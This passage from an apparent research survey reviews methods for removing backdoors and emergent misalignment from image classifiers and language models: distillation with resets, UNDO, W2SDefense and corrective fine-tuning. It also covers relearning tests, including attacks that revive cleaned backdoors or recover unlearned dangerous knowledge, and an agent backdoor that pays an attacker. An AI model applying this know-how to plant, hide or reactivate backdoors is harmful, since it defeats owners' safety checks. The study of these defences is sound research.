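| CIFAR-10, WaNet (the trigger is a slight warping) | 97.2 / 93.5 | 1.0 / 92.3 | 9.9 / 92.1 |
| CIFAR-10, average of six | 97.2 / 92.7 | 21.3 / 92.0 | 3.7 / 91.6 |
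| Traffic signs, BadNets | 100.0 / 97.2 | 100.0 / 99.8 | 0.0 / 96.8 |
| Traffic signs, average of six | 97.5 / 97.9 | 54.9 / 99.8 | 0.5 / 97.1 |

On CIFAR-10, most of the reset's advantage over fine-tuning came from one backdoor, shown in the second row. Over the other five, average attack success was about 6% after fine-tuning and 4% after the reset. The traffic-sign results are better evidence for the reset, because four of the six backdoors survived fine-tuning with success rates of 59% or more, while none exceeded 2% after the reset. However, fine-tuning improved accuracy on traffic signs, which distillation could hardly do because the student was learning from a teacher that made mistakes.

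The choice of layers mattered less than one would expect from the method's design. Pang and colleagues compared three ways of distributing the same amount of resetting in CIFAR-10 models. Concentrating it in the later layers left attack success at 3.7% and accuracy at 91.6%, and spreading it evenly gave almost the same result (3.9% and 91.4%). Concentrating it in the early layers lowered attack success to 2.1% but reduced accuracy to 86.3%, probably because the student could not relearn basic visual features from the teacher's probabilities alone.

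A backdoored teacher is safe only if the repair images do not trigger its backdoor, even slightly. When the defender cleaned CIFAR-10 models with images from a different dataset, Tiny-ImageNet, a backdoor triggered by faint random noise still worked 62% of the time. With traffic signs as the repair images, the warping backdoor still worked 84% of the time, and average accuracy fell to 83%. Pang and colleagues suspect that some of these images contain patterns similar to the triggers. In support of this, adding more Tiny-ImageNet images made three backdoors with subtle triggers more successful, although more clean data normally helps the defender.

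Cleaning also worked less well against heavier poisoning. Attack success after cleaning was 3% when the attacker had put a BadNets trigger on 10% of the training images, but 19% when the trigger was on 20% of them. None of the six backdoors was designed to survive distillation.

### Resetting only the suspected neurons

Resetting a fifth of the network is a blunt measure if the backdoor depends on only a few weights. Min, Pham and Sun (2024), in *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples*, tried to find those weights first. They looked only at the final layer of an image classifier, which has one neuron (unit) for each label:

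1. Raise the model's loss on clean images until its accuracy on them falls below 20%.
2. Measure how much the weights of each final-layer neuron changed, and flag any neuron with an unusually large change.
3. Restore the original model and give only the flagged neurons new random weights.
4. Retrain the whole network on the clean images with correct labels, with a penalty that pushes the flagged neurons' weights away from their old direction.

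The first step resembles the label scrambling in SEAM, but this method uses it only for diagnosis and then discards the damaged model. The reasoning is that a neuron involved in a backdoor has extra weights for the trigger, and that these weights change a great deal when the model is trained to give wrong answers.

In one example, a ResNet-18 had a backdoor triggered by a faint blended pattern. The diagnosis flagged two of its ten output neurons, one of which corresponded to the attacker's target label. Resetting them changed 1,026 of the network's roughly 11 million weights. Attack success fell from 99.9% to 28% after three epochs of retraining, and to 0.5% after eight. Accuracy fell from 93.5% to 90.4%.

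The table shows average results, in per cent, for up to 12 kinds of backdoor. The defender had clean data equal to 1% of the training set.

| Network and dataset | Attack success before | Attack success after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 98.2 | 1.2 | 90.1 | 90.7 |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 94.9 | 2.5 | 91.9 | 97.1 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 97.0 | 0.0 | 64.1 | 66.3 |
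| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 93.2 | 0.0 | 50.3 | 54.9 |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 95.5 | 12.7 | 88.4 | 86.5 |
| VGG19, traffic signs | 93.2 | 10.6 | 97.2 | 95.7 |
| VGG19, CIFAR-100 | 96.4 | 0.5 | 61.5 | 61.4 |
| VGG19, Tiny-ImageNet | 99.8 | 1.5 | 50.9 | 49.7 |

With one attack excluded, the method lowered the average accuracy of the ResNet-18 models by one to two points on three of the datasets and hardly changed it on CIFAR-10. That attack had badly damaged the models before cleaning began, leaving accuracy at 43% on traffic signs and 2% on Tiny-ImageNet. Retraining recovered more than 54 points in both cases, and including these gains in the average makes the method appear to improve accuracy.

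Results were less reliable on VGG19, an older design. On traffic signs, five of the seven backdoors included in the average disappeared completely, while the other two kept success rates of 34% and 40%. The first step identifies neurons only in the final layer, so trigger detectors in earlier layers may survive and still affect the output by another route.

Min and colleagues report that a higher learning rate removed the remaining backdoors on VGG19 with little loss of accuracy. But an owner who can't measure attack success would not know that a higher rate was needed. The published learning rates also ranged from 0.001 to 0.1, depending on the network and dataset. The method did not stop the more sophisticated attacks when the clean data equalled only 0.1% or 0.2% of the training set.

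### UNDO: unlearn, damage and distil

Both image methods depend on repair data that do not bring out the unwanted behaviour. This is harder to arrange for a language model with an unwanted capability, such as knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, because ordinary training text may call on it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, therefore suppress the capability before the reset. Their method, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), has three steps:

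1. **Unlearn.** Train the model on examples of the unwanted capability until it no longer shows it. This produces a suppressed model with weights θ.
2. **Perturb.** Copy the suppressed model and damage all of the copy's weights.
3. **Distil.** Train the damaged copy to match the suppressed model's outputs on unlabelled text.

The damage in the second step follows the formula

$$\theta' = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N$$

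where $N$ is a set of random weights of the kind used to start a new network, and β sets the size of this noise. With α = 0 the copy is unchanged. With α = 1 and β = 1 it is a completely new network. With β = 0 the formula only shrinks the weights, as in the two-weight example.

The last two steps address a known weakness of unlearning: brief retraining can usually restore the capability, even in a model that closely imitates the outputs of one that never had it. Distillation passes on only a model's outputs, so a student that starts as a new network does not inherit whatever remains of the capability in the teacher's weights. Lee and colleagues found that such students relearned the capability much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases nearly as slowly as models that had never learned it. But training a new student takes about as much compute as training the original model,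 and UNDO saves some of that compute by keeping part of the old weights.

The experiments with UNDO used two small models trained from scratch. The first had 100 million parameters and learned from two billion tokens of text, half English and half Korean. The goal was to remove its knowledge of Korean. The second had 300 million parameters and learned arithmetic along with English text. The goal was to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. In both cases, the first step trained the model to assign equal probability to every possible next token when given unwanted material.

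Each cleaned model then went through a relearning test of 500 steps on the unwanted material. The researchers tried ten learning rates and counted the one that restored the most. They scored robustness as

$$\text{Robustness} = \frac{P_{\text{UNDO}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{filtered}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

where $P$ is performance on the unwanted task after relearning. "Unlearned" is a model that had only the first step, and "filtered" is one trained from scratch without the unwanted material. For an invented case, suppose the unlearned model relearns to 80% accuracy, the filtered one to 20% and the UNDO model to 35%. Robustness is then (35 − 80) / (20 − 80) = 0.75. A score of zero means no improvement over simple unlearning, and a score of 1 means that relearning is as hard as first learning.

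Robustness rose with α in both tests. For Korean the rise was roughly linear, and even α = 0.2 had a noticeable effect. For multiplication and division, α had to reach about 0.55 before relearning became much harder. The size of the noise mattered much less, and shrinking alone also worked, so most of the benefit came from weakening the old weights.

The amount of repair training rose with α too. At α = 0.6, repair took about 35% of the original training data in the language test and 20% in the arithmetic test. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on filtered data and used 60–80% as much computation. That reduction is modest, but filtering also requires labelling all the training data, whereas UNDO needed labels for only about 0.01%.

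The first step did some damage to the retained skills before the reset. In the arithmetic test, it lowered accuracy on addition and subtraction from 87.5% to 79.5%. Repair could stop once the student reached 95% of its teacher's performance, which would be about 75.5%. The student learns from the suppressed model, so errors from the first step tend to carry over. When Lee and colleagues used an unlearning method that had damaged the retained arithmetic more and removed less of what it targeted, distillation also produced a less robust student.

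### A weaker result on a larger model

The more realistic test used Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with two billion parameters, and WMDP, a set of questions about dangerous biology and cyberattacks. UNDO made the relevant knowledge harder to relearn, but it also lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about five points on average. Other unlearning methods offered a similar balance between safety and ability, so UNDO no longer had the clear advantage it had on the small models.

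Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little repair. They distilled on 300 million tokens, which is 0.015% of the two trillion on which Google had trained the model. They used α = 0.25 because the model did not recover from stronger damage:

| α | MMLU accuracy after repair |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would give 25%. If Gemma-2-2B needed the same share of its training data as the small language model did at α = 0.6, the repair would take 700 billion tokens, more than 2,000 times what the researchers used. A large developer could afford that, but someone who had downloaded the model probably could not.

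The same experiments showed that attackers can use resets too. In some of the relearning attacks, the researchers shrank all the weights by 5% before retraining. This made the knowledge much easier to recover from models protected by RepNoise, a rival method that scrambles a model's internal representations of harmful material.

A later paper, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), pursues the same goal without damaging the model. It argues that unlearning usually changes a model's internal representations along their strongest directions, which are also the easiest for an attacker to change back. Its method removes those directions before calculating the unlearning loss, so that training has to change the weaker ones instead. This would avoid having to repair the whole model, but like UNDO, it starts from examples of what the model should forget.

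### The choice of teacher

UNDO's first step needs examples of the unwanted behaviour, which limits how it could apply to malicious alignment. An owner who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger has no such examples, but could skip that step and distil from the suspect model, as Pang and colleagues did. Examples of emergent misalignment are easy to collect, since the model gives harmful answers to everyday questions. But for the same reason, distilling from the suspect model on ordinary questions could rebuild the bad behaviour in the student.

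A separate clean model avoids both problems. In *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024) used one for W2SDefense, a method with no reset. They fine-tuned BERT, a small and much older language model, on clean examples of the task. BERT then served as the teacher while the large backdoored model trained on the same examples with LoRA. The loss trained the large model to match the correct labels and BERT's output probabilities, and it penalised the distance between the two models' last hidden states ("feature alignment").

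In a test of classifying film reviews by sentiment, where the trigger was a pair of rare letters, attack success in Llama 3 was 99.8% after ordinary LoRA training and 2.2% after W2SDefense. Accuracy was about 96% in both cases. In Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, attack success after cleaning was between 2% and 7%, and model size had no clear effect. On a summarisation task, the method lowered attack success from 95.6% to 0.2%. It was less effective when the task was to sort news articles into four topics, where a backdoor triggered by a particular sentence structure still succeeded 38% of the time in Llama 3 and 47% in Vicuna, a model derived from an earlier Llama.

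Zhao and colleagues also tested the parts of the loss separately. The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, for film reviews with a fixed sentence as the trigger:

| Parts of the loss | Llama 3 | Vicuna | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 99.9 | 90.2 | 83.1 |
| Labels and distillation | 84.3 | 91.2 | 68.5 |
| Labels and feature alignment | 5.4 | 5.8 | 32.6 |
| All three | 9.1 | 10.9 | 10.9 |

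Feature alignment accounted for most of the improvement, and distillation from the clean teacher had little effect without it. A likely reason is that both models already classify most clean reviews correctly, so their output probabilities barely differ and the distillation loss is small. Their hidden states are not similar at the start, so making the large model's match BERT's requires a big change on every input, and some of that change may extend to triggered inputs.

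If this explanation is right, W2SDefense may have the same weakness as training on pirate-style answers, whose effect disappeared once the models learned to talk normally again. The low rates for W2SDefense come from tests with the alignment still in place, so they don't show whether the backdoor would return after further training.

A small teacher such as BERT can classify film reviews almost as well as a much larger model, but it could not demonstrate most of what a modern assistant does. The suspect model is the only teacher certain to have all the abilities its owner wants to keep, which is the main argument for combining it with a reset. Pang and colleagues and Min and colleagues tested resets against backdoors only in image classifiers, and Lee and colleagues tested them in language models only against unwanted capabilities. How well either approach would work on a language model with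 a harmful disposition depends on how much damage the disposition can survive compared with the model's useful abilities. These experiments did not measure that.

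## Whether corrective training removes broad misalignment

Training on ordinary good answers can counter broad misalignment directly, which makes it easier to remove than a backdoor. In one experiment, training on 120 good examples almost eliminated it on the usual test questions. But prompts that resemble the original harmful training data can still bring some of it back.

### How researchers produce and measure it

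Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the standard procedure in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw, without any comment or warning. On new coding tasks, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

To test for broader effects, they asked the model eight open questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They collected many answers to each question, and another language model (the "judge") scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. In the usual version of the test, an answer is coherent if it scores above 50 for coherence, and a coherent answer is misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment:

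$$\text{Misalignment rate} = \frac{\text{coherent answers with an alignment score below 30}}{\text{all coherent answers}}$$

The rate was about 20% for the fine-tuned GPT-4o, about 50% for GPT-4.1 after the same training, and zero for the original GPT-4o. These figures depend heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the fine-tuned GPT-4o's rate was only 6% on a wider set of 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

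Models did not become broadly misaligned when trained on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the assistant's apparent intent matters more than the code. They also found that misalignment was more common when a question resembled the training data. For example, asking for the answer as a Python string raised the rate, even in models that had seemed aligned on the plain questions.

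### Reversal with a few good examples

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-4o model on secure code after training on insecure code had misaligned it. After about 120 examples, its misalignment rate on their set of 44 questions was 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), reports 0%. Fine-tuning on a similar amount of correct health advice instead lowered the rate to 0.5%, so the good examples did not have to come from the same field as the harmful ones.

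Recovery was less complete on a broader set of tests, where every kind of misaligned behaviour declined but some had not returned to their original level after 180 training steps. The model trained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that good examples from the original field reverse more of the harmful training's effects, while examples from another field mainly stop those effects from spreading.

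In *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment*, Tennant, Timm and colleagues misaligned a Llama 3 model with dangerous medical advice and then, to correct it, trained it on 1,600 questions and answers that expressed optimism about AI. Misalignment fell back to its original level. The researchers had expected this, on the theory that a model learns how an AI behaves partly from what people write about AI.

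A commenter on their post suggested a simpler explanation, that any further training might have made the model forget the medical advice. The health-advice result supports this, since that data had nothing to do with AI. But correct health advice still shows an assistant being helpful, so a better test of simple forgetting would use neutral text with no assistant in it. Neither study included such a test.

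### Misalignment that needs a cue

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) repeated the correction with far more data and a harder test. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest chat. The requests came from a public dataset, and GPT-4.1 wrote the answers. They asked the models the usual eight questions both on their own and with a standing instruction to fill in a code template and give the answer as a Python string.

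After 10,000 good examples, the misalignment rate on the plain questions was close to zero. With the coding prompt it was 0.41%, about ten times higher, and the misaligned answers were concentrated in two of the eight questions. The original GPT-4o gave none with the same prompt. The 0.41% is only about ten of 2,400 answers (100 per question from each of three training runs), but the same pattern appeared in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and when the good examples came from Alpaca. In DeepSeek-V3.1, some misalignment remained even after about 43,000 good examples.

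They also tried diluting the insecure code by mixing it with good chat in a single round of training:

| Training | GPT-4o, plain questions | GPT-4o, coding prompt | GPT-4.1, coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix with 20% insecure code | below 0.4% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| Mix with 90% insecure code | below 0.4% | 25.0% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good examples | near zero | 0.41% | above zero |

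With the coding prompt, GPT-4o showed more than 50 times as much misalignment after training on the 20% mix as after the two-stage training. The amount of good data can't explain this, because insecure code made up about 38% of the two-stage examples (6,000 of 16,000), a larger share than in the mix. Later training therefore removed far more misalignment than dilution did, but some remained.

The two-weight model gives a similar result if the second component of the input stands for a coding context instead of a trigger. An ordinary question is (1, 0) and a question with a coding cue is (1, 1). A positive output represents a good answer and a negative output represents a harmful one. Training on insecure code pushes the output for (1, 1) towards −2, while training on good chat pushes the output for (1, 0) towards 1.

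| Training | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Ordinary question | Question with coding cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Insecure code | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Insecure code, then good chat | 1 | −1.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Insecure code, then secure code | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Insecure code and good chat mixed | 1 | −3 | 1 | −2 |

Training on insecure code alone changes both weights equally, and the change in $w_1$ makes answers to ordinary questions harmful too. Training on good chat afterwards restores $w_1$ but does not change $w_2$. If the two are mixed in training, the good chat keeps $w_1$ at 1, so $w_2$ has to fit all of the insecure code. Although no one planted a backdoor, the result is exactly the backdoored model from earlier.

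Dubiński and colleagues propose a similar explanation, in which harmful training changes both a model's general tendencies and those tied to a context, and good data mainly corrects the general ones. The two-weight model exaggerates what later training leaves behind, since GPT-4o gave good answers to more than 99% of the questions with a coding cue. The two-weight model also suggests that secure code would correct the coding context more fully than chat does. That fits what Wang and colleagues found about insecure code, but Dubiński and colleagues used only chat and general instructions as corrective data.

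The cue that triggers misaligned answers can also be a topic. In another experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

"Inoculation prompting" can leave a similar problem. During the harmful training, developers add an instruction that makes the bad behaviour expected, so that the model does not learn to behave badly in general. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" showed much less misalignment when tested without that instruction. But some harmless instructions brought the misalignment back, including one that described the model as a "maximally truth-seeking AI".

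These experiments were small, but Dubiński and colleagues cite a more realistic one by MacDiarmid and colleagues, whose models learned to cheat on tasks during reinforcement learning. Safety training on chat-style prompts then eliminated misalignment in chat-style tests, but up to 70% of the misalignment remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent.

### Repeated misalignment and realignment

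If corrective training removed the misalignment completely, the model should be about as hard to misalign again as it was at first. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with LoRA on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, and then on the risky advice again. Throughout, they asked the model the usual eight questions and collected 50 answers to each.

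Misalignment fell sharply within about 40 safe examples. The second round of risky advice then had little effect, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, risky advice misaligned the model again. They saw similar trends with medical advice.

The paper's abstract and results describe this control differently. According to the abstract, rapid realignment largely disappeared once the lengths were similar. In the results, the model still realigned soon after the switch to safe advice and lost only its resistance to renewed misalignment. The experiment therefore doesn't refute the earlier reports of fast reversal, but it shows that one round of correction gives no lasting protection. Rao and colleagues do not say whether the model became misaligned faster the second time, which would suggest that some of the first misalignment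 had survived the correction.

It is unclear why the length of the answers mattered. The model may have learned to associate risky advice with short answers, so that length became a cue like the coding template. Longer answers also contain more words to learn from, which may have made each safe example more effective.

In the version with long safe answers, gradients were smaller during the safe training than during either round of risky training. Rao and colleagues suggest that the model was easier to realign than to misalign. The length of the safe answers may partly explain this result too, because averaging over more words tends to produce smaller gradients.

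### A character the model already had

If harmful training only brings out a malicious character that the model had already learned (the persona explanation), corrective training only has to restore the helpful assistant. That would explain why so little data is enough.

Wang and colleagues found evidence for this inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into distinct features, in this case about two million. One feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and harmful fine-tuning made it more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and weakening it in misaligned models reduced misalignment.

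Vetter and colleagues found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature raised an aligned model's misalignment rate to as much as 62%, and adjusting single features returned misaligned models almost to normal. The features responded to stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on such stories did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers based on the same material did. Training a model to answer as a villain may therefore have more effect than training it on stories about villains.

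Nadaf tested whether the character exists before harmful training begins. He gave an unmodified Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct identical answers under two descriptions of the speaker, one as reckless and one as cautious. Since the answers were the same, any difference in the model's internal state had to come from the description. In each of four fields, including code and medicine, four directions captured most of this difference. The subspaces formed by these directions overlapped between fields 657 times more than random subspaces would.

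Nadaf then removed this subspace from the model's internal state while fine-tuning it on harmful advice, or added it to the original model:

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Harmful fine-tuning alone | 27.7% |
| Harmful fine-tuning with the subspace removed throughout | 0.0% |
| Harmful fine-tuning with a random subspace removed throughout | 27.5% |
| Subspace added to the original model, without fine-tuning | up to 45.4% |

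The last row is the strongest evidence for the persona explanation, because the model became misaligned without any harmful training. The second row is harder to interpret because removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the harmful advice itself, so there may have been nothing to spread to other topics.

Intervening after the harmful training was much less effective. Removing the subspace while the model wrote its answers eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. Nadaf also tried to edit the subspace out of the weights. After one such edit, about 97% of the subspace had re-formed, and the misalignment returned as easily as in an unedited model. All the edits translated the subspace into weights in the same way, so a better edit might work. The study also covers only one model, which had already been instruction-tuned, so it can't show whether the character dates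 from pretraining.

### Forgotten safety training

Harmful fine-tuning might instead cause misalignment by making the model forget its safety training, just as harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. Corrective examples would then work by restoring what the model had forgotten. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) tested one prediction of this idea. If the model reverts to its pretrained behaviour, it should be most harmful on the questions where the pretrained model was most harmful.

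They compared the pretrained and misaligned models question by question, mainly using Qwen2.5 models with 32 billion parameters. The models' harmlessness scores were only weakly related, with an average correlation of about 0.3 on each of three sets of questions, so the pretrained model's scores account for about 9% of the variation in the misaligned model's scores. Even that may overstate the role of forgetting, since some questions are likely to draw harmful answers from any model.

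Zhang and colleagues could predict 20–50% of the variation in misalignment across questions from the model's internal response to each one before the harmful training. But this worked with both the pretrained model and the safety-trained one, so it doesn't favour forgetting as the explanation. It shows only that a model's earlier state influences where misalignment appears.

Models that had no safety training to forget provide stronger evidence against the forgetting explanation. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Betley and colleagues found misalignment in a Qwen model that had received only pretraining.

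Ceasing to refuse harmful requests is also a different effect from becoming broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues report that models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, and that models trained to accept such requests did not become broadly misaligned.

Forgetting may still contribute to misalignment. Vetter and colleagues found that harmful training weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant, and strengthened malicious ones. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that reactivating some of the weakened features realigned the models, but suppressing many of them in the original model did little to misalign it. This suggests that the helpful character can suppress a malicious one, but that losing it is usually not enough on its own to cause misalignment.

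Models that forget more of their old knowledge can be less misaligned. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on false versions of recent news events, with no harmful content. All the models learned to state the false version, but the more strongly a model still represented the true one internally, the more misaligned it became. The correlation across 12 facts was 0.96, apart from one outlier about Pluto that they discuss separately. A model that gives answers it internally represents as false may be acting like a dishonest character. This is a risk for continual learning because updates often contradict what a model has already learned and may overwrite it only partly.

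Harmful training may also damage a model's ability to portray characters at all. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, asked GPT-4o to answer a questionnaire about moral values as 100 different people. It chose one of the two ends of the scale in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code, so part of the damage comes from fine-tuning of any kind. Its answers also became less consistent when the researchers repeated a question. A low misalignment rate after corrective training wouldn't show whether the model had recovered this ability.

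### The cost of deleting a character

The evidence favours the persona explanation, though it also suggests that harmful training somewhat weakens the helpful character. If this explanation is right, the model had the malicious character before it saw the harmful data, and a few thousand good answers do little to change it. Corrective training would then only stop the model from using that character, not make the model forget it.

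Deleting it might also remove something useful, because a model needs some idea of how a swindler talks in order to write fiction or recognise fraud. In a further experiment, Nadaf prevented harmful fine-tuning from changing the weights along directions that misaligned models have in common. This slightly reduced the model's preference for misaligned answers, but its score for how readily it can portray a bad adviser on request fell from 9.31 to 3.50. With an equally strong restriction on random directions, the score was 9.56.

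An owner may not need to delete the misaligned character. The original GPT-4o presumably had it too, yet gave no misaligned answers even with the coding prompt. A fair standard for corrective training is therefore a model that never received the harmful data, and the corrected GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41 percentage points more often than that. Dubiński and colleagues could measure this gap because they knew the harmful data was code. An owner who didn't know that would have little reason to test the model by asking for life advice formatted as a Python string.

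## How to tell removal from suppression

A low attack success rate is weak evidence that a backdoor has been removed. A model owner who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the rate and can only test guesses. Even with the right trigger, a backdoor that works with probability $p$ on each triggered input has a $(1-p)^n$ chance of producing no successes in $n$ tests. That chance is still about 5% when $p = 3/n$, so 100 tests without a success are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

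The attack success rate also doesn't measure what remains in the weights. In the two-weight model, a change of style brought the rate to zero but left the trigger's weight unchanged. If a behaviour is gone, teaching it to the cleaned model should be as hard as teaching it to a model that never had it.

### Same outputs, different relearning speeds

A relearning test needs a control model that never had the behaviour and gets the same brief retraining, because the retraining itself teaches the behaviour. An attack success rate of 60% after retraining is little evidence that the behaviour was suppressed rather than removed if the control also reaches 60%.

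Lee and colleagues used this test on models that already behaved as if they had never learned the unwanted ability. For each of the two small models in their UNDO experiments, they trained an "oracle" of the same size without the unwanted material (Korean for one, multiplication and division for the other). They then distilled each oracle into two students. One started as a copy of the original model, so it had the unwanted ability at first, and the other started from random weights.

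Both students learned to match the oracle's probabilities on wanted and unwanted material until almost no mismatch remained, so ordinary questions could hardly have distinguished them. Lee and colleagues then put both students and the oracle through the same relearning test as the UNDO models, and recorded the best result from any learning rate every five steps.

The student that started as a copy of the original model quickly recovered the unwanted ability, while the one that started from random weights improved much more slowly, with a learning curve close to the oracle's. The same pattern appeared at every learning rate. Both students had the same teacher and data, so the difference came from their starting weights.

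A small change to the two-weight model shows how this can happen. Replace the trigger's single weight with two weights in sequence: $d$, which detects the trigger, and $r$, which connects the detector to the output. The trigger's contribution is their product. If $e$ is the error and $\eta$ the learning rate, one gradient step on a triggered input changes the product by about

$$\Delta(d\,r) \approx -\eta\, e\,(d^2 + r^2)$$

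Suppose a suppressed model has $d = 3$ and $r = 0$, and a model that never had the backdoor has $d = 0.1$ and $r = 0$. The product $dr$ is zero in both, so their outputs agree on every input. But the suppressed model still has a detector, and retraining only has to reconnect it. The first step of retraining changes the product 900 times as much in the suppressed model, because the change is proportional to $d^2 + r^2$, which is 9 in that model and 0.01 in the other.

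The result of a relearning test also depends on the retraining data and on which weights may change. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) examined a model that had unlearned facts about invented authors. When the researchers supplied the opening words of an answer, the model completed it with the supposedly forgotten name 90% of the time, more often than when they gave it only the question. The paper concludes that unlearning had mainly suppressed the standard wording of the answers. Retraining on similarly worded sentences might therefore bring the names back without teaching them. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studied a small artificial network and found that recovery of a suppressed feature depended on which parts of the network could learn.

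### Reactivating cleaned image classifiers

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested image classifiers that several leading methods had apparently cleaned of backdoors. They briefly retrained the models on a small set of images, a few of which carried the trigger. Attack success then averaged about 82% in models cleaned by one of the best methods and 85% in models cleaned by another. It stayed low in models that had never had a backdoor and in models cleaned with real triggered images and correct labels, so thorough cleaning is possible when the defender knows the trigger.

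Zhu and colleagues repeated the test when they evaluated BI-BAU, their method of training on imitated triggers. They report that retraining raised attack success above 80% "in most cases" for three leading cleaning methods, while clean models were resistant to it. In their detailed results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, however, only 12 of 30 combinations of method and backdoor ended above 80%, and in three of those the cleaning had failed before any retraining. The table gives averages over ten backdoors, in per cent. The fourth column comes from a separate test that used specially altered inputs and left the cleaned model's weights unchanged.

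| Cleaning method | Attack success after cleaning | After brief retraining | With altered inputs | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTI-DBF | 25.5 | 68.3 | 56.2 | 85.9 |
| ANP | 17.1 | 51.4 | 45.0 | 86.3 |
| SAU | 10.8 | 77.7 | 45.7 | 84.4 |
| PAM (from Min and colleagues) | 12.9 | 45.2 | 30.7 | 83.1 |
| BI-BAU | 3.9 | 12.5 | 5.8 | 84.2 |
| Idealised unlearning with real triggered images | 0.4 | 10.0 | 1.5 | 87.4 |

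Of the three leading methods (the first three in the table), SAU had the lowest attack success after cleaning and the highest after retraining. An owner who compared only attack success after cleaning would have chosen the method whose backdoors came back most strongly.

BI-BAU came close to the idealised method on average, but its results varied. After retraining, attack success was 34% for the SIG backdoor. It reached 55% in a vision transformer with a BadNets backdoor, although a version of BI-BAU given the attacker's label kept it below 1%. The idealised method also did poorly on the Refool backdoor, where attack success returned to 71%. The results don't include a figure for clean models on each backdoor, so it is unclear how much of BI-BAU's 12.5% came from traces of the old backdoor and how much the models learned anew during retraining.

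A backdoor can survive cleaning even when the attack success rate is low afterwards. In a test on four backdoors, BI-BAU's extra terms made only a small difference to attack success immediately after cleaning, but after retraining, attack success was 66% without them and 5.5% with them.

### Traces inside the model

Researchers can also look for a backdoor in a model's internal activity. Huang and colleagues did this with an agent that had originally transferred money to an attacker when the user's IP address was in a certain range. They planted a second backdoor, triggered by formal writing, and then trained the agent to unlearn it. Afterwards, the agent also responded normally to the original trigger. They then used a "J-lens", which estimates the words that the activity in each layer makes more likely. Words for the normal response dominated the last layers, but words connected with the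 original backdoor still appeared among the top ten in intermediate layers.

This is a single example, read at one position in the text. Before the cleaning, backdoor-related words had also been prominent when the IP address was harmless and the backdoor stayed inactive, so their presence doesn't prove that the agent recognised a trigger. Huang and colleagues also built the lens from their backdoor and cleaning data instead of the general text used in the original method, which may have made such words more prominent. The study did not compare the agent with one that had never had the backdoor.

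The behavioural results show more clearly that agents can still recognise a trigger after they have mostly stopped taking the harmful action. Agents that had learned to announce the second backdoor's trigger and decline the harmful action still announced it every time, and had almost stopped taking the action. But they were trained to do exactly that, so the result is weak evidence about how often recognition survives when agents aren't trained to preserve it.

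A surviving trace matters if later training can attach an action to it. In the detector example, $d = 3$ is harmless while $r = 0$, but it makes relearning much faster. The rerouted backdoors are a real example, since some of the old triggers set off a new harmful action. Any capable language model needs to recognise formal writing, French and the name Reykjavik, so recognising a trigger is evidence of a leftover backdoor only if the cleaned model distinguishes it from other text more strongly than a never-backdoored model does. Recognition can even be useful if the agent reports the trigger to its owner.

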